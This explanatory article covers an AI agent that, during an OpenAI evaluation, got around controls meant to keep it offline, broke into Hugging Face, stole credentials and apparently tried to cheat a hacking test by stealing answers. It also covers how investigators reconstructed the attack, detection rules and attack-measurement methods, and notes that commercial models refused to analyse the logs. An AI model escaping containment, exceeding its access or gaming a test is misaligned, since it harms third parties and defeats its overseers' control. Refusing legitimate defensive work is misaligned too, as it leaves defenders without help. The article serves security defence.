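The intruder was an AI agent. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that the incident occurred during an evaluation of its models. In August, it reported that the models had been running with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills by stealing the answers, according to its later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such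 tests.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but in a similar break-in, an intruder with the right stolen credentials could poison data or replace a model. Signed hashes would then help the company show what had changed.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to pick out real signals from the daily noise in security telemetry. The software flagged the attack after linking several signals, as no single alert had revealed it. The company has not published the software's false positive rate. Since the intrusion, it has changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

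The investigation that followed was a much larger job, with a timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly one every 22 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face warned that agents increase both the number of routes an attacker can test and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

Investigators and their language-model agents rebuilt the attack as follows.

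1. Recover the intruder's own logs from an outside computer that it had used as a base.
2. Use a language model to decode most of the intruder's disguised code.
3. Match the logged actions to commands and to records from Hugging Face's own systems.
4. Group the actions into about 6,280 clusters.
5. Work out the order of events, list the credentials involved, and separate real damage from decoys.

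Hugging Face estimates that its agents did in hours what would usually have taken days. This is encouraging, but the task was easier than hunting because the agents started with a log of the intruder's actions and did not have to find a few malicious events among millions of harmless ones. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, agents that had to do this missed nearly all of the malicious events. Most defenders will also lack the intruder's logs. Hugging Face obtained them while stopping the attack and would otherwise have had to rely on its own records.

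Commercial language models unexpectedly refused to analyse the logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs in-house. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

### Ordinary rules that apply

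Elastic, a security software company, compared public reports of the intrusion with its existing detection rules. The rules check for four results that an intruder has trouble avoiding, whatever its method.

| Stage | What the rules look for | Records to search |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on a processing machine | A data-processing program that starts a command line or a download tool | Process logs |
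| Stealing credentials | A program that reads stored keys or searches for secrets | Process and file logs |
| Using the credentials | A burst of requests for secrets, or an account active from a new address | Cluster and cloud audit logs |
| Communicating with the attacker | A connection to an unfamiliar site, often after the program encodes data | Network logs |

None of these rules is specific to machine learning. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise concludes that the intruder used familiar techniques, though its speed and autonomy were new. It recommends giving automated accounts few privileges and short-lived credentials, both of which suit a zero-trust architecture. A stolen credential can still satisfy a policy engine, but these limits reduce what the thief can do with it and for how long.

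Elastic's comparison was a demonstration of its software on made-up data based on the public reports, not a test, and Elastic does not claim to cover everything the agent tried. The comparison shows that suitable rules exist, but not how soon they would have raised an alert or how many false alerts they would have produced.

Elastic also lists signs that an intruder may be an AI agent, such as repeating actions that already succeeded or following a skilled step with a badly formed command. It recommends using these signs only as context for other alerts. That seems wise, since human intruders also make mistakes and future agents may make fewer.

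### What practitioners say about the threat

Surveys of people who build and run models could reveal attacks that never become public. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a July 2022 seminar that opened with the results of one such survey, by Grosse and colleagues. Practitioners answered "Why do so?" when asked whether they secured their machine learning systems. People from industry at the seminar repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

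These answers show what practitioners considered urgent, not how many attacks they faced. An organisation that sees no reason to protect its models probably has little reason to log their inputs. Without those logs, it would miss most evasion attacks, which would reinforce its belief that there are none.

Others in the industry give a more specific reason for their lack of concern. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, not finding an adversarial example. The VirusTotal incident fits this view, since the files' identical compile times helped expose them.

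That reasoning dates from before language-model agents could do much of the engineering. The agent that broke into Hugging Face tried thousands of approaches in a few days, and most of its failures barely set it back. If agents can also build and vary attacks on models with little effort, methods that were once too much trouble may become worthwhile. The intrusion does not show that this has happened, because the agent attacked ordinary software.

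Current advice on monitoring goes further than those 2022 attitudes. ATLAS recommends logging the inputs and outputs of deployed models. For agents, it also recommends logging intermediate steps, data access, tool use and identities.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

Every record described above leaves out the attacks that nobody noticed. This *selection problem* affects the mix of recorded attacks as well as their number. Suppose attackers make 1,000 crude attempts and 100 sophisticated ones, and defenders notice half of the crude attempts but only 1% of the sophisticated ones. The record will contain 500 crude attacks and one sophisticated one. Sophisticated attacks are 9% of the total but only 0.2% of the record, so anyone who used the record to set priorities would conclude that they almost never happen.

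The numbers are invented, and the real ones could be quite different. Incident records would look much the same if sophisticated attacks were rare, so we cannot tell from those records alone whether they are.

Defenders can estimate how many attacks occurred by planting harmless test attacks. If hunters who don't know about the test find 10 of 50 planted attacks, their detection rate is about 20%. If they also find four real attacks in the same period, the best estimate of the total number of real attacks is 4 / 0.2 = 20. This assumes that real attacks are as easy to find as planted ones, but adaptive attackers would try to make their attacks harder to find.

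Random audits don't rely on that assumption about the hunters. The defender thoroughly examines a random sample of the inputs that raised no suspicion. If a sample of 10,000 contains no attacks, the defender can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.03% of the rest. For a service that passes 10 million inputs a day, up to about 3,000 attacks a day could still get through. The estimate also depends on the examination being good enough to recognise attacks that the detector missed.
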